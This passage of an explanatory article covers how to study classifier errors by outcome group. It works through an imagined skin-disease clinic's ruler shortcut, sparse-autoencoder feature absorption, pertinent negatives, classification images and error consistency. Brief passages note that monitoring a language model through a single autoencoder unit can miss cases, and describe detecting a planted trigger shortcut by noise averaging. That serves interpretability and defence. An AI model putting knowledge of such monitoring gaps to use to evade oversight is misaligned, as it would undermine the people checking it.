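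A later study supports the shortcut explanation but doesn't exclude the alternative. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) investigated why networks detected pneumothorax better in one sex than in the other. The gap was statistically significant when the data kept the natural difference in how often men and women had drains, but not when the researchers balanced the data by drain. They concluded that the drain shortcut caused a large part of the gap. However, balancing by drain also balances anything that usually accompanies a drain, including how far the lung has collapsed.

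*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that some positive labels in this collection belong to images taken after treatment. If the lung has already re-expanded, the answer "no pneumothorax" describes the image correctly but still counts as a false negative. To guard against this, the researchers repeated their main test on a second collection, in which a radiologist had outlined every pneumothorax.

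The drain was discovered because a radiologist could see it and knew what it meant. Reviewing errors doesn't require anyone to list the possible subgroups beforehand, but it depends on the reviewer noticing a pattern. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes a different weakness in checking performance by recorded attributes. Properties of the image signal itself can also make a network fail, and hospital records don't contain them.

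### A detector that skips certain words

Misses can also correct a mistaken idea of what part of a model does. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that converts a language model's internal activity into a large set of units, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope each unit represents one understandable property, so that an active unit means the property is present.

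Such a unit is in effect a small classifier, with "active" as its positive answer. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested units against an easily verified property, the first letter of a word. In an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, unit 6510 seemed to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.81 out of a maximum of 1. But the unit stayed inactive on "short", even though the language model had the information. The model could spell the word, and a linear probe on the model's activity classified it correctly.

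The team found the information in unit 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short". They switched off units one at a time and measured how far the model's score for the correct first letter fell relative to its scores for the other letters. For "short", switching off unit 1085 had by far the largest effect. They then removed only the component of this unit that pointed in the probe's "starts with S" direction. After that, switching the unit off no longer had a significant effect, so this component had caused the drop. Unit 1085 aligns only about a fifth as well with the S direction as unit 6510 does, but it was about five times as active on "short" as unit 6510 is on other S words, so it contributed about as much.

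Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, where a specific unit activates in place of a general one, so the general unit misses some cases it should detect. They traced it to autoencoder training, which penalises having many units active at once. The word "short" always starts with S, so an autoencoder that represents both facts with one unit avoids activating a second.

They reproduced the effect with four invented features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder learned one clean unit for each. When one feature occurred only together with another, as "short" does with S, the unit for the general feature became active only if the specific feature was absent, so the specific feature was an opposing cue in that small example.

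Whether the same holds for unit 6510 depends on its value before the autoencoder sets negative values to zero. A value near zero would mean weak evidence, and a clearly negative one would mean opposition. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) sorts units in this way to study a related problem, in which units drop out across inputs even though the meaning stays the same. At the noun of interest, most of the lost units in autoencoders for Gemma models were near zero, while those for Mistral-7B were almost all negative. Units can therefore drop out for different reasons in different models.

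To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues started from the false negatives. They took words that the probe classified correctly but for which all the main units for the letter stayed inactive. They counted a word as absorbed if one other unit had clearly the largest effect on the spelling and also pointed in the letter's direction:

absorption rate = absorbed words / words that the probe correctly identifies

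Every autoencoder tested, several hundred in all, showed absorption, and the rate was higher in autoencoders with more units or with fewer units active at once. The measured rate is probably too low, because it leaves out cases in which absorption is spread across several units or the main unit is only weakly active. The measure also fails in the later layers of Gemma-2-2B, where the model has already moved the spelling information to another position in the text. Researchers still use the first-letter test. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends it to families of concepts and also measures partial absorption.

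The gaps had been easy to overlook because researchers usually interpret a unit by reading the inputs that activate it most, all of which are positive answers. Unit 6510 looks like a reliable detector for S on those inputs. Finding the misses requires knowing every case in which the unit should have been active, which is possible for first letters but not for a vague property such as deception. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids this problem by generating artificial data from 16,384 known features, so researchers can calculate each unit's precision and recall.

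When a unit misses an absorbed word, the autoencoder as a whole may still represent it. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of a unit that is active in seven of ten cases while other units cover the remaining three. The unit's recall is 70%, although the autoencoder represents the concept in all ten cases. Someone who monitored the model using only that unit would still overlook three of the ten cases.

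### Why most true negatives say little

Suppose a second clinic has a better model, which uses only the sign and ignores rulers. Both models answer "healthy" for all 9,120 of the first clinic's true negatives, since these photographs contain neither cue, so inspecting them can't reveal which model uses rulers. A model that relied on tape, ink or anything else missing from these photographs would also answer "healthy" for all of them.

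Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni measured the difference between the groups on 1,115 text messages, 138 of them spam. For each message, they counted the word patterns that their classifier had matched, and averaged the counts within each outcome group:

| Outcome group | Messages | Patterns favouring "spam" | Patterns favouring "not spam" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 115 | 22.4 | 13.6 |
| False positives | 5 | 20.4 | 15.6 |
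| False negatives | 23 | 11.3 | 8.0 |
| True negatives | 972 | 3.7 | 3.0 |

The last column includes a constant that favours "not spam" in every message. Before any adjustment for relations between patterns, this constant was 5.8, far more than the weight of any pattern. A message that matches no pattern therefore gets a spam probability of about 0.3%. The classifier answers "not spam" by default, and answers "spam" only when the spam patterns outweigh everything else.

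False negatives matched about three times as many spam patterns as true negatives, but only half as many as true positives did. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni conclude that the false negatives usually contained some evidence of spam, but not enough. The counts don't show whether that evidence was too weak by itself or was outweighed by opposing patterns, because one pattern with a large weight can matter more than ten with small weights.

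True negatives contained much more evidence in the team's other two datasets, of clothing reviews and hotel reviews. The constant was small in both, at 0.26 and 0.69. Among the clothing reviews, true negatives matched 17.4 patterns on average, compared with 14.9 for true positives, and about 11.5 of those 17.4 patterns favoured the negative answer. Bad reviews use distinctive words, such as "disappointed" and "worthless", so a reader can learn from these true negatives what the classifier treats as a complaint.

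The positive class makes up about half of both review datasets but only 12% of the text messages. The negative classes also differ, because a bad review is a recognisable kind of text, while "not spam" covers everything else people write to each other. Three datasets are too few to show which difference matters more, but in most searches for something rare, such as disease or fraud, the negative class is also varied.

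Methods that explain an answer by finding the words responsible for it work poorly for default answers. In *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, Martens and Provost concentrated on why a document falls into a class of interest, such as hate speech, and found that they also needed what they call "hyper-explanations". For a default answer, the useful explanation may be that the document contains no evidence for any class.

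### Explanations built on what is absent

The absence of a specific feature can be informative. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, give the example of a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever. These symptoms fit both flu and pneumonia, but the patient has no chills and is not coughing up phlegm, so a doctor will probably diagnose flu. The missing symptoms are pertinent negatives, features whose absence is necessary for the answer.

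To find them for a neural network, the team searched for the smallest addition δ to an input x₀ that would change the answer. Their program minimised this sum:

c · f(x₀, δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖(x₀ + δ) − AE(x₀ + δ)‖₂²

The term f measures how far the original answer's score exceeds that of the next most likely answer, so it falls as the gap narrows. The next two terms keep the addition small and confined to few places. In the last term, AE is a network that has learned to reproduce ordinary inputs and reproduces strange ones badly, so the term favours realistic results. The numbers c, β and γ set the relative weights of the terms. The program may add to the input but not remove anything from it.

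For a handwritten 3, the search found that adding a short horizontal line at the top would change the answer to 5, so the network answered "3" partly because that line was absent. The team also applied the method to company invoices. Experts judged the results for 45 of them and accepted about 95% of the pertinent negatives. In one case, the network rated an invoice low-risk because the supplier was registered and had a business identification number. The pertinent negative was a supplier in a high-risk country, and the expert agreed that this would have raised the risk.

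A pertinent negative is something missing from the picture whose absence supports the answer, like the line at the top of the 3, whereas a negative attribution marks something in the picture that counts against the answer. Dhurandhar and colleagues expect pertinent negatives to help most when two classes are close, like flu and pneumonia. When the classes are as different as a microwave and an aeroplane, so many things are missing that a list would overwhelm the reader.

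In the clinic, the smallest change in score that would turn a true negative into a positive answer is the one point added for a ruler. A search that could draw realistic rulers might therefore find the shortcut by editing a photograph of healthy skin. But it would give the same result for all 9,120 true negatives, so searching a handful would be enough. The evidence would also come from the edited photograph, which the model now calls diseased, not the original. *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that finding a pertinent negative is equivalent to finding a counterfactual edit.

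The method is harder to apply to ordinary photographs. In the images of handwritten digits, black pixels mean that nothing is there. Hesse and colleagues point out that black pixels in a photograph can be part of the scene, so it is unclear whether the network is responding to something black or to something missing.

Hesse and colleagues define a network as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an input lowers the score. The score for "Irish setter", for example, may be higher when no snout typical of another breed is visible. An attribution for a photograph of a setter can't highlight such a snout, because the photograph doesn't contain one. They therefore compute the setter score on photographs of other breeds and look for parts with negative attributions.

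The imaginary sticker lowers the score for "disease", so few photographs with a sticker become true positives, and heat maps of the true positives would seldom reveal the cue. Heat maps of the negative answers would show it, provided that they explain the "disease" score and distinguish what raises it from what lowers it. The tester could then add a sticker to a true positive and check whether the score falls.

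### Which true negatives deserve a look

True negatives with scores just below the threshold contain almost enough evidence for a positive answer. At a threshold of 1.5, for example, the clinic's 380 healthy photographs with a ruler are all true negatives with a score of one, while the other 9,120 true negatives score zero. A random sample of 20 true negatives would contain, on average, about one photograph with a ruler, whereas the 20 with the highest scores would all have one. Sorting by score helps only if the scores differ, so it doesn't help at a threshold of 0.5, where every true negative in the clinic scores zero.

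Other true negatives are useful because they contain a suspected shortcut and the model still classified them as negative. Suppose a reviewer sees hair in a quarter of the clinic's false positives at the original threshold of 0.5 and begins to suspect that it is a shortcut. If a quarter of the 9,120 true negatives also show hair, then hair did not produce the answer "disease" in 2,280 photographs. Even one clear example refutes the claim that hair alone is always enough to produce that answer. The same search finds no counterexample for the ruler, because all 380 healthy photographs with a ruler are false positives.

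In the experiment by Winkler and colleagues, adding one scale bar produced false alarms on all 107 harmless moles. With a different scale bar, the classifier still correctly rejected 47 of them, so whether that bar produced a false alarm depended on the mole.

Such a control refutes only the claim that the cue is sufficient at that threshold. The cue may still raise the score, as the ruler does when the threshold is 1.5, so the tester should compare the scores with and without it. The cue must also be as visible in the control as in the errors that made the tester suspect it, since a ruler cut off at the edge of a photograph may have no effect on the score. Another cue may also have hidden its effect by lowering the score. In the version of the model that penalises stickers, a healthy photograph with a ruler and a sticker scores −2 and is a true negative. When the tester erases the sticker,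 the score rises to 1 and the answer changes to "disease", which shows that the ruler is sufficient when the sticker is absent.

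## Comparing the groups to isolate a cue

A ruler in every false positive would mean little if every true negative had one too. The evidence lies in the difference between two groups, and its meaning depends on what the two groups have in common. For the clinic at its original threshold, the comparisons look like this:

| Comparison | In common | Photographs with the sign | Photographs with a ruler |
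|---|---|---|---|
| False positives and true negatives | Label: healthy | 0% and 0% | 100% and 0% |
| True positives and false negatives | Label: diseased | 93% and 0% | 35% and 0% |
| True positives and false positives | Answer: "disease" | 93% and 0% | 35% and 100% |
| False negatives and true negatives | Answer: "healthy" | 0% and 0% | 0% and 0% |
| True positives and true negatives | Neither | 93% and 0% | 35% and 0% |

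### Same label, different answers

The false positives and true negatives all come from healthy people, so the disease can't explain any difference between the two groups. Any difference that isn't due to chance must be related to how the model classifies photographs of healthy people. Of the two cues, only the ruler differs between these groups, so this comparison isolates it.

Comparing true positives with false negatives gives a less tidy result, because both cues are more common among the true positives. Sorting the 500 diseased photographs by both cues separates their effects:

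| Diseased photographs | With a ruler | Without a ruler |
|---|---|---|
| With the sign | 120 of 120 found | 280 of 280 found |
| Without the sign | 30 of 30 found | 0 of 70 found |

The ruler changes the answer only when the sign is missing.

Comparing true positives with true negatives can be misleading because they differ in both label and answer, so a difference between them may have nothing to do with the model. Suppose the disease is more common in old people, so that 60% of the diseased photographs and 20% of the healthy ones show wrinkled skin. Suppose also that the model ignores wrinkles, and that within each class they are equally common with and without the sign or a ruler. Wrinkles then appear in 60% of true positives and 20% of true negatives, and look like a cue. The difference disappears when the label is held fixed, since wrinkles appear in 60% of both true positives and false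 negatives, and in 20% of both false positives and true negatives. Comparing false positives with false negatives would also be misleading, because wrinkles would be more common in the false negatives and so seem to count against disease.

As with the chest drains, holding the label fixed doesn't separate a cue from whatever usually accompanies it, such as glare from a lamp that doctors might switch on whenever they use a ruler.

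### Same answer, different labels

Comparing groups with the same answer but different labels shows real differences between ill and healthy people that the model's answer doesn't reflect. The sign is present in 93% of true positives and no false positives, so a doctor who reviewed the 810 positive answers and kept only those with the sign would discard all 380 false positives but also miss 30 ill patients.

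Photographs with the sign still score higher than those with only a ruler, so the model does not ignore the sign. A reviewer who finds a difference like this should check the scores before deciding that the model lacks the information.

Since neither the scores nor the recorded cues separate false negatives from true negatives, a better model would need a feature that nobody has recorded yet. In the imagined case, one candidate would be wrinkles, which appear in 42 of the 70 false negatives (60%) and 1,824 of the true negatives (20%). The difference is real, but it would be far too weak for a diagnosis because so few of the patients with negative answers are ill. A dermatologist might find a better cue in the skin itself by comparing the false negatives with photographs of healthy patients.

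### Correlations that selection creates

Comparing only true and false positives can be misleading. In the whole collection, rulers are more common in photographs of the ill (30%) than of the healthy (4%). Among the 810 positive answers, the link is reversed, because 150 of the 530 with a ruler (28%) are right, compared with all 280 without one. A second model trained on only these 810 photographs to weed out false alarms would therefore learn to treat a ruler as a sign of health.

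The reversal occurs because a healthy person's photograph gets a positive answer only if it contains a ruler, whereas most ill patients' photographs get one because of the sign. The second model would be useful for filtering the first model's positive answers at this threshold, but not for learning how rulers relate to disease.

Selection also distorts the relation between cues inside a single group. Among all 500 photographs of diseased patients, a ruler appears in 30% of those with the sign and 30% of those without it. Among the true positives, it appears in 30% of those with the sign and 100% of those without it, because the 70 photographs with neither cue are false negatives. A reviewer who read only the true positives might think that doctors use a ruler when they can't see the sign.

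Recombining the groups removes this effect. True positives and false negatives make up the whole diseased class, so a reviewer can tabulate the model's answers or scores against each cue over all 500 photographs, as in the table of recall above. Cues that occur together in the clinic, like the ruler and the lamp, are still hard to tell apart. A reviewer can separate them by assigning one at random, for instance by tossing a coin for each photograph and pasting in a ruler if it lands heads. Researchers who study human vision have done something similar since the 1990s, treating every pixel of an image as a possible cue.

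### The classification image

In a typical experiment, a person sees an image that may contain a faint target and answers "yes" or "no", thousands of times. Each image has fresh random noise on it, like the static on an old television. Sometimes the noise happens to resemble the target and tips the answer towards "yes". The experimenter sorts the noise patterns by outcome group, averages each group pixel by pixel, and combines the four averages into a picture called the classification image. Abbey and Eckstein (2014), in *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise*, give a formula that, for noise with independent pixels, becomes

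template = (n̄_TP + n̄_FP) − (n̄_FN + n̄_TN)

Each n̄ is the average noise in a group, excluding the target. The template estimates the weight the observer gives each pixel. The formula can be rearranged as (n̄_TP − n̄_FN) + (n̄_FP − n̄_TN), the sum of the two comparisons that hold the label fixed. Because the noise is random, it is unrelated to the label, and its pixels are uncorrelated with each other.

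In three of the four kinds of noise that Abbey and Eckstein used, neighbouring pixels resembled each other, so a pixel that the observer ignored could show up in the averages because it was next to one the observer used. They corrected for this by multiplying each noise pattern by the inverse of the noise's covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of pixels varies together. They could do this because they had designed the noise and knew its correlations, whereas nobody designed the correlations in a clinic's photographs.

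A classification image can show that an observer uses evidence the task doesn't require. In an experiment described in Ahumada (2001), *Classification Image Weights and Internal Noise Level Estimation*, an observer viewed two short lines side by side and judged whether the right line was level with the left or one pixel higher. The left line never moved, so an ideal observer would use only the pixels on the right. After 1,600 trials, the classification image had weights on both sides. The observer was evidently comparing the lines, presumably because he was unsure of their exact position on the screen.

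### Why an error is worth more than a success

The formula subtracts averages, not sums, so a few errors count as much as many correct answers. Ahumada recalls that this choice was arbitrary, made because the averages from errors looked clearer in the early images. He later worked out why this happens when the observer is linear.

Such an observer multiplies every pixel by a weight, adds up the results and answers "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. Scale the weights so that the noise's contribution to the total, z, follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Within one class the target's contribution is constant, so the answer is "yes" whenever z exceeds some cut-off t. Let p be the share of the class for which this happens. The average of z in that group is

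(1/p) ∫ z f(z) dz, from t to infinity, = f(t)/p

where f is the density of the normal distribution, f(z) = e^(−z²/2)/√(2π). The integral is simple because z·f(z) is the derivative of −f(z). The rest of the class, with share 1 − p, has an average of −f(t)/(1 − p). Both groups have the same f(t), so the size of the shift depends only on the group's share of its class. A smaller group has a larger shift.

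Any noise pattern that leaves the weighted total unchanged has no influence on the answer, so it averages out in every group. What remains in each group's average is the template, multiplied by that group's shift. For a linear observer with the clinic model's recall of 86% and false-positive rate of 4%, the shifts are:

| Outcome group | Share of its class | Average shift, in standard deviations |
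|---|---|---|
| True positives | 86% | +0.26 |
| False negatives | 14% | −1.59 |
| False positives | 4% | +2.15 |
| True negatives | 96% | −0.09 |

The average false negative is 6.1 times as far from zero as the average true positive, and the average false positive is 24 times as far from zero as the average true negative.

Errors are also rarer, so their average keeps more random noise, but their larger shift more than makes up for this. The noise left in each pixel has a standard deviation of roughly 1/√N for N patterns, which is 0.12 for 70 misses and 0.05 for 430 hits. The shift is about 13 times this noise for the misses and 5 times for the hits, so the misses give the clearer picture.

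The ratio of 6.1 doesn't depend on the observer being linear or the noise being normal. The averages of the two groups, weighted by size, must add up to the average of the whole class, so the smaller group's average must be further from the class average. In the clinic's photographs, rulers appear in 30% of all diseased cases and 34.9% of the true positives, a difference of 4.9 points. They appear in none of the false negatives, a difference of 30 points, which is again 6.1 times as large. The linear model also gives the size of the shift and guarantees that all four averages show the same template.

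People don't always give the same answer to the same image. Ahumada models this as a threshold that varies randomly from trial to trial, which shrinks all four shifts by the same factor, so their ratios don't change. He also derives how much weight each comparison should get. The simple formula is best if both kinds of image are equally common and equally prone to error. Otherwise, the more common and more error-prone kind should get more weight. With the clinic's figures, the healthy comparison would count about seven times as much as the diseased one, mainly because there are so many healthy photographs.

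### When the observer isn't linear

Abbey and Eckstein call linearity a strong assumption and warn that the classification image may be distorted when the observer is not linear. Comparing the two halves of the formula tests this assumption. For a linear observer, true positives minus false negatives should give the same pattern as false positives minus true negatives, though the strength may differ.

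In Ahumada's doctoral work of the 1960s, listeners tried to detect a tone in noise. Their ratings followed the sound energy in a very narrow band of frequencies when the tone was present, and in a wider band when it was absent. No single linear filter can produce both results. The clinic's two comparisons also disagree, since one shows only the ruler and the other shows both cues. The cause there is simpler, because the sign never appears on healthy skin and so the healthy photographs can't reveal its effect.

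A classification image may even be blank if the observer is nonlinear. Lu and Liu (2006), in *Computing dynamic classification images from correlation maps*, showed three people short films in which 11 points of light traced a figure walking forwards or backwards. Each person judged 10,000 noisy films and was right 71% to 75% of the time, so something in the films was guiding the answers. Yet neither the standard formula nor a refined version by Murray, Bennett and Sekuler (2002) produced a discernible image. The refined version adjusts the weights if an observer favours one answer, as all three people did with "forwards", and otherwise matches the standard formula.

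Lu and Liu then calculated the correlation between each pixel's noise and the answers, which uses the same four averages but gives more weight to the larger groups. This produced clear images, in which all the moving points seemed to matter about equally. They conjectured that the brain processes such movement nonlinearly, but they could not describe the nonlinearity. A blank classification image is therefore poor evidence that an observer uses no cue.

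### Templates from neural networks

A tester can also leave the target out of every example, so that every "yes" is a false positive and every "no" is a true negative. Huber and co-workers (2011) asked hundreds of people to look for faces in 480 images of pure noise, and found that scattered dark patches led people to see illusory faces.

A neural network can classify far more noisy images than a person can. Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, applied the four-group formula to a network that distinguished handwritten ones from sevens, using about 10 million noisy digits. The template highlighted the regions that separate the two digits. It grew fainter as they increased the noise, but was still recognisable when the images contained only noise.

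They then gave a million images of pure noise to a network that classified the ten digits with 99.2% accuracy, and averaged the images it assigned to each digit. The averages for 0 to 7 looked like those digits. But the network labelled most of the noise images "8", and it classified the average of those images as a "2".

To measure how much the averages captured, Borji and Lin used them as a crude classifier, giving each test image the label of the average that it matched best:

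| Classifier studied | Accuracy of its noise averages | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Network for handwritten digits | 25.8% | 10% |
| Logistic regression for handwritten digits | 47.6% | 10% |
| Network for CIFAR-10, small colour photographs | 23.7% | 10% |
| ResNet-152 for ImageNet | 0.18% | 0.1% |

Logistic regression adds up weighted pixels, so it is close to the linear observer in the derivation. Its averages worked better than the network's but didn't look like digits to a person. How recognisable a template looks is therefore a poor guide to how well it captures the classifier. Recovery was incomplete even for this nearly linear classifier, since its actual weights reached 83.8% when used in the same way.

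The method barely worked on ImageNet. ResNet-152 assigned none of the million noise images to 564 of the 1,000 classes, so those classes had no false positives to average. GoogLeNet assigned all million to a single class. The noise images were much smaller than the photographs used to train these networks, which saved computation but may have made the results worse.

The averages did reveal shortcuts that Borji and Lin had planted. They drew a small cross in the top left corner of half the zeros in a training set and relabelled those zeros as ones. The resulting network was nearly perfect on clean test digits, so an ordinary confusion matrix would not have revealed the shortcut. But when they added the cross to every zero in the test set, the network classified them all as ones. The noise averages showed a strong spot at the cross's position, and two similar experiments, one of them with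 CIFAR-10 photographs, gave the same result. Averaging the network's sensitivity to each pixel over the training images, much as a saliency map does, showed the spot only faintly. The planted marks always had the same shape and position, which suits a method that averages pixel by pixel. Averaging would blur out a ruler whose position and angle varied between photographs.

### Do two models make the same mistakes?

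Borji and Lin suggested that, because the digit averages are recognisable, such networks might extract features as human vision does. A more direct test is to check whether people and networks fail on the same images. Two models with the same confusion matrix can make their errors on entirely different inputs, in which case they can't be using the same cues in the same way.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, compare two classifiers image by image and count how often both are right or both are wrong. This number is high for any two accurate classifiers, whatever they have learned. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, the agreement expected by chance is

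c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

For two models that are each 95% accurate, this is 0.9025 + 0.0025, or 90.5%. Error consistency measures how far the observed agreement, c_obs, exceeds chance, as a share of the largest possible excess:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A κ of 1 means the two classifiers are right and wrong on exactly the same images, and a κ of 0 means they agree no more than chance would predict.

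Suppose the second clinic's model, which uses only the sign, also classifies the first clinic's 10,000 photographs. It is right about 9,900 of them, and the original model is right about 9,550. Both are right on 9,520 and both are wrong on 70, so they agree on 95.9%. Chance alone would give 94.6% agreement, so κ is only 0.24. Because one model makes far more errors than the other, κ could not have been higher than 0.35 here. The 410 disagreements are more useful than κ. They involve 380 healthy people and 30 ill patients, and every one of their photographs has a ruler and no sign. Comparing the two models can therefore isolate the shortcut even if nobody suspects it, but this requires a model that doesn't use the shortcut.

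Geirhos and colleagues compared people with image networks of the time on 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The average κ between two people was 0.33. ResNet-50, a standard network, had a κ of 0.07 with people. CORnet-S, a network designed to imitate the primate visual system, had no higher κ with people, but its κ with ResNet-50 was 0.71. The networks therefore tended to fail on the same pictures as each other, but not on the same pictures as people. Networks with higher accuracy on ordinary photographs did not agree more with people on these pictures, although they agreed somewhat more on plain black silhouettes.

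A low κ is stronger evidence that two classifiers work differently than a high κ is that they work alike. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two sorting programs can use different methods and still return the same list every time, so even perfect agreement would not prove that two classifiers use the same method. Shared errors may also come from wrong labels or from images that contain too little information. The two clinic models share 70 misses only because neither has a cue for those patients.

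## How class imbalance changes the evidence in each group

The program that always answers "healthy" is 95% accurate in the clinic without using any information from the photographs. Its answers are 9,500 true negatives and 500 false negatives. At this threshold, the clinic's model differs from the program only on the 810 photographs it labels "disease", and gives the same answer on the other 9,190. Those 810 labels correct 430 of the program's false negatives but turn 380 of its true negatives into false positives, so accuracy rises by only half a percentage point.

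### One model at three prevalences

Suppose the clinic lends its model to a specialist hospital, where half of the photographs show disease, and to a screening programme, where only 0.5% do. Assume that diseased skin looks the same in all three places, and so does healthy skin. The model then still finds 86% of the diseased cases and wrongly flags 4% of the healthy ones. For 10,000 photographs in each place, the counts are:

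| Prevalence | True positives | False negatives | False positives | True negatives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,300 | 700 | 200 | 4,800 | 96% |
| 5% | 430 | 70 | 380 | 9,120 | 53% |
| 0.5% | 43 | 7 | 398 | 9,552 | 10% |

In the screening programme, nine out of ten alarms are false, although the false-positive rate is still 4%. As *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) points out, even a small rate can produce many false positives if the negative class is much larger. The model is now less accurate (96%) than the program that always answers "healthy" (99.5%).

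Now suppose that a reviewer doesn't know the model's rule and is considering two hypotheses: that it uses only the sign, or that it uses the sign or a ruler. The hypotheses predict different answers only for photographs with a ruler and no sign. The model labels all of these "disease", so each one is evidence against the first hypothesis:

| Prevalence | Among the true positives | Among the false positives | Total |
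|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 300 of 4,300 | 200 of 200 | 500 |
| 5% | 30 of 430 | 380 of 380 | 410 |
| 0.5% | 3 of 43 | 398 of 398 | 401 |

As the disease becomes rarer, the total amount of evidence changes little, but most of it shifts from the true positives to the false positives. At every prevalence, 7% of the true positives and all of the false positives separate the two hypotheses. Whether a false positive comes from the hospital or the screening programme, it shows that something other than the sign was enough for the model to predict the disease. For a fixed model, imbalance therefore changes how many examples each group contains and how hard they are to find, but not what one example in a group means.

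This assumes that only prevalence differs. Disease in a real screening programme might also be earlier and fainter than in a hospital. The model would then miss a larger share of cases, and the missed cases would look different.

### The cost of finding a miss

When every photograph already has a label, a program can list all the misses at once. A model in daily use produces answers before anyone knows the truth, so a doctor has to examine people to find out which answers were wrong. If the doctor picks cases at random from the negative or the positive answers, finding ten errors takes roughly this many examinations:

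| Prevalence | Ten false negatives, among negative answers | Ten false positives, among positive answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79 | 220 |
| 5% | 1,300 | 21 |
| 0.5% | only 7 exist | 11 |

In the screening programme, a doctor who wanted all seven misses would expect to examine about 8,400 of the 9,559 people with negative answers.

In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, the psychologists Klayman and Ha (1987) asked when it makes sense to test a rule on cases that it predicts to be positive. Such tests can show that a prediction is wrong, although many other psychologists regarded the habit of using them as a bias because it looks like a search for agreement. For a rare property, a positive prediction is more likely to be wrong than a negative one.

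The reason is simple if the rule predicts about as many positives as there really are. The numbers of false positives and false negatives are then equal, but the false positives come from a small pool and the false negatives from a large one. If p is the prevalence,

error rate among positive predictions / error rate among negative predictions = (1 − p) / p

At a prevalence of 5%, if a model predicts as many positives as exist, the error rate among its positive answers is 19 times the rate among its negative answers. The clinic's model predicts 810 positives when only 500 exist, so its ratio is higher, at about 62. Of its positive answers, 47% are wrong, compared with 0.8% of its negative answers. Klayman and Ha compare searching for misses of a rare condition to looking for a needle in a haystack.

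Testing only positive predictions can still miss every error. In an experiment by Peter Wason, people had to discover a rule for sets of three numbers, given "2, 4, 6" as an example that fitted it. Many guessed "increasing by 2" and tried sets such as "6, 8, 10", which always fitted because the real rule was any increasing numbers. Only a set that broke their guess could have shown them it was too narrow. The clinic's model is also too narrow at a threshold of 1.5, where all 400 positive predictions are right and all 100 errors are among the 9,600 negative ones. Low prevalence makes errors easier to find among positive predictions only if some of those predictions are wrong.

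Another way to find misses is to check how the model classified people known to be ill. The model misses 14% of diseased cases at any prevalence, so about 71 confirmed patients would yield ten misses in either the hospital or the clinic. The screening programme has only 50 patients in total, too few to expect ten misses. The misses found also depend on how the patients were identified. If the clinic learns of a miss only when the patient returns with worse symptoms, its collection will leave out the mild cases.

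The harm an error does matters as well as how hard it is to find. Klayman and Ha suggest that an employer who mainly fears hiring incompetent people should check the applicants judged competent. For a serious infectious disease, they recommend checking people who tested negative, even though few of them will have it, because a missed case does more harm than an unnecessary treatment.

### Rare examples are not always informative

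An example's answer can help to choose between two hypotheses only if they predict different answers for it. False negatives are the rarest group at 5% prevalence, but they don't help to choose between the two hypotheses about the ruler, because both predict "healthy" for all 70. In the screening programme, false positives are much more common than false negatives or true positives, and they supply 398 of the 401 useful photographs.

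Which group to inspect also depends on the question. Someone who wants to know which forms of the disease the model can't recognise would need to look at the 70 misses, and would learn nothing from the 380 false positives.

This is consistent with the earlier result that a smaller group's average lies further from its class average, because that distance depends on the group's share of its class, not on prevalence. With seven misses instead of 700, the group's average is noisier but just as far from the class average.

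If healthy people are the rare class, false negatives become easier to find than false positives. Suppose that a fourth site photographs only people whom doctors already strongly suspect of having the disease, and 95% of its 10,000 photographs show it. The model produces 8,170 true positives, 1,330 false negatives, 20 false positives and 480 true negatives. The baseline is now a program that always answers "disease", and the model differs from it only in its 1,810 negative answers, nearly three-quarters of which are wrong. A doctor would need to examine about 14 negative answers to find ten false negatives, but about 4,000 positive answers to find ten false positives.

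These misses are easy to find, but they still can't show whether the model uses rulers. Almost all the evidence for that is now in the true positives, where 570 cases have a ruler and no sign, compared with 20 among the false positives. A reviewer would have to pick those 570 out from the 7,600 true positives that show the sign.

Klayman and Ha doubt that people would keep the same labels when most cases are positive. They suggest that if 80% of a population had a disease, researchers would probably treat immunity as the property to explain. The rare class would then be the positive one again, and the earlier advice about where to look for errors would apply.

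### What summary curves count

A false positive also counts differently in different summaries of performance. The AUC used in earlier sections is the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall instead, and average precision estimates the area under it. Both measures can be calculated for the clinic's model and for the second clinic's model, which uses only the sign (tied scores count as half in the AUC):

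| Prevalence | Sign or ruler: AUC | Sign or ruler: average precision | Sign only: AUC | Sign only: average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5% | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 0.5% | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

AUC stays the same when prevalence changes because recall and the false-positive rate are each calculated within one class. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) found that the AUCs of six trained models stayed mostly flat, except for small fluctuations at very low prevalence. Average precision falls as prevalence falls, even though neither model has changed, so average precision values from datasets with different prevalences are not directly comparable.

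By both measures, the model with the shortcut does better than the model without it at every prevalence. Rulers are more common in photographs of diseased skin, so using them helps the model rank the photographs. Neither measure shows that this improvement would disappear if the clinic stopped using rulers.

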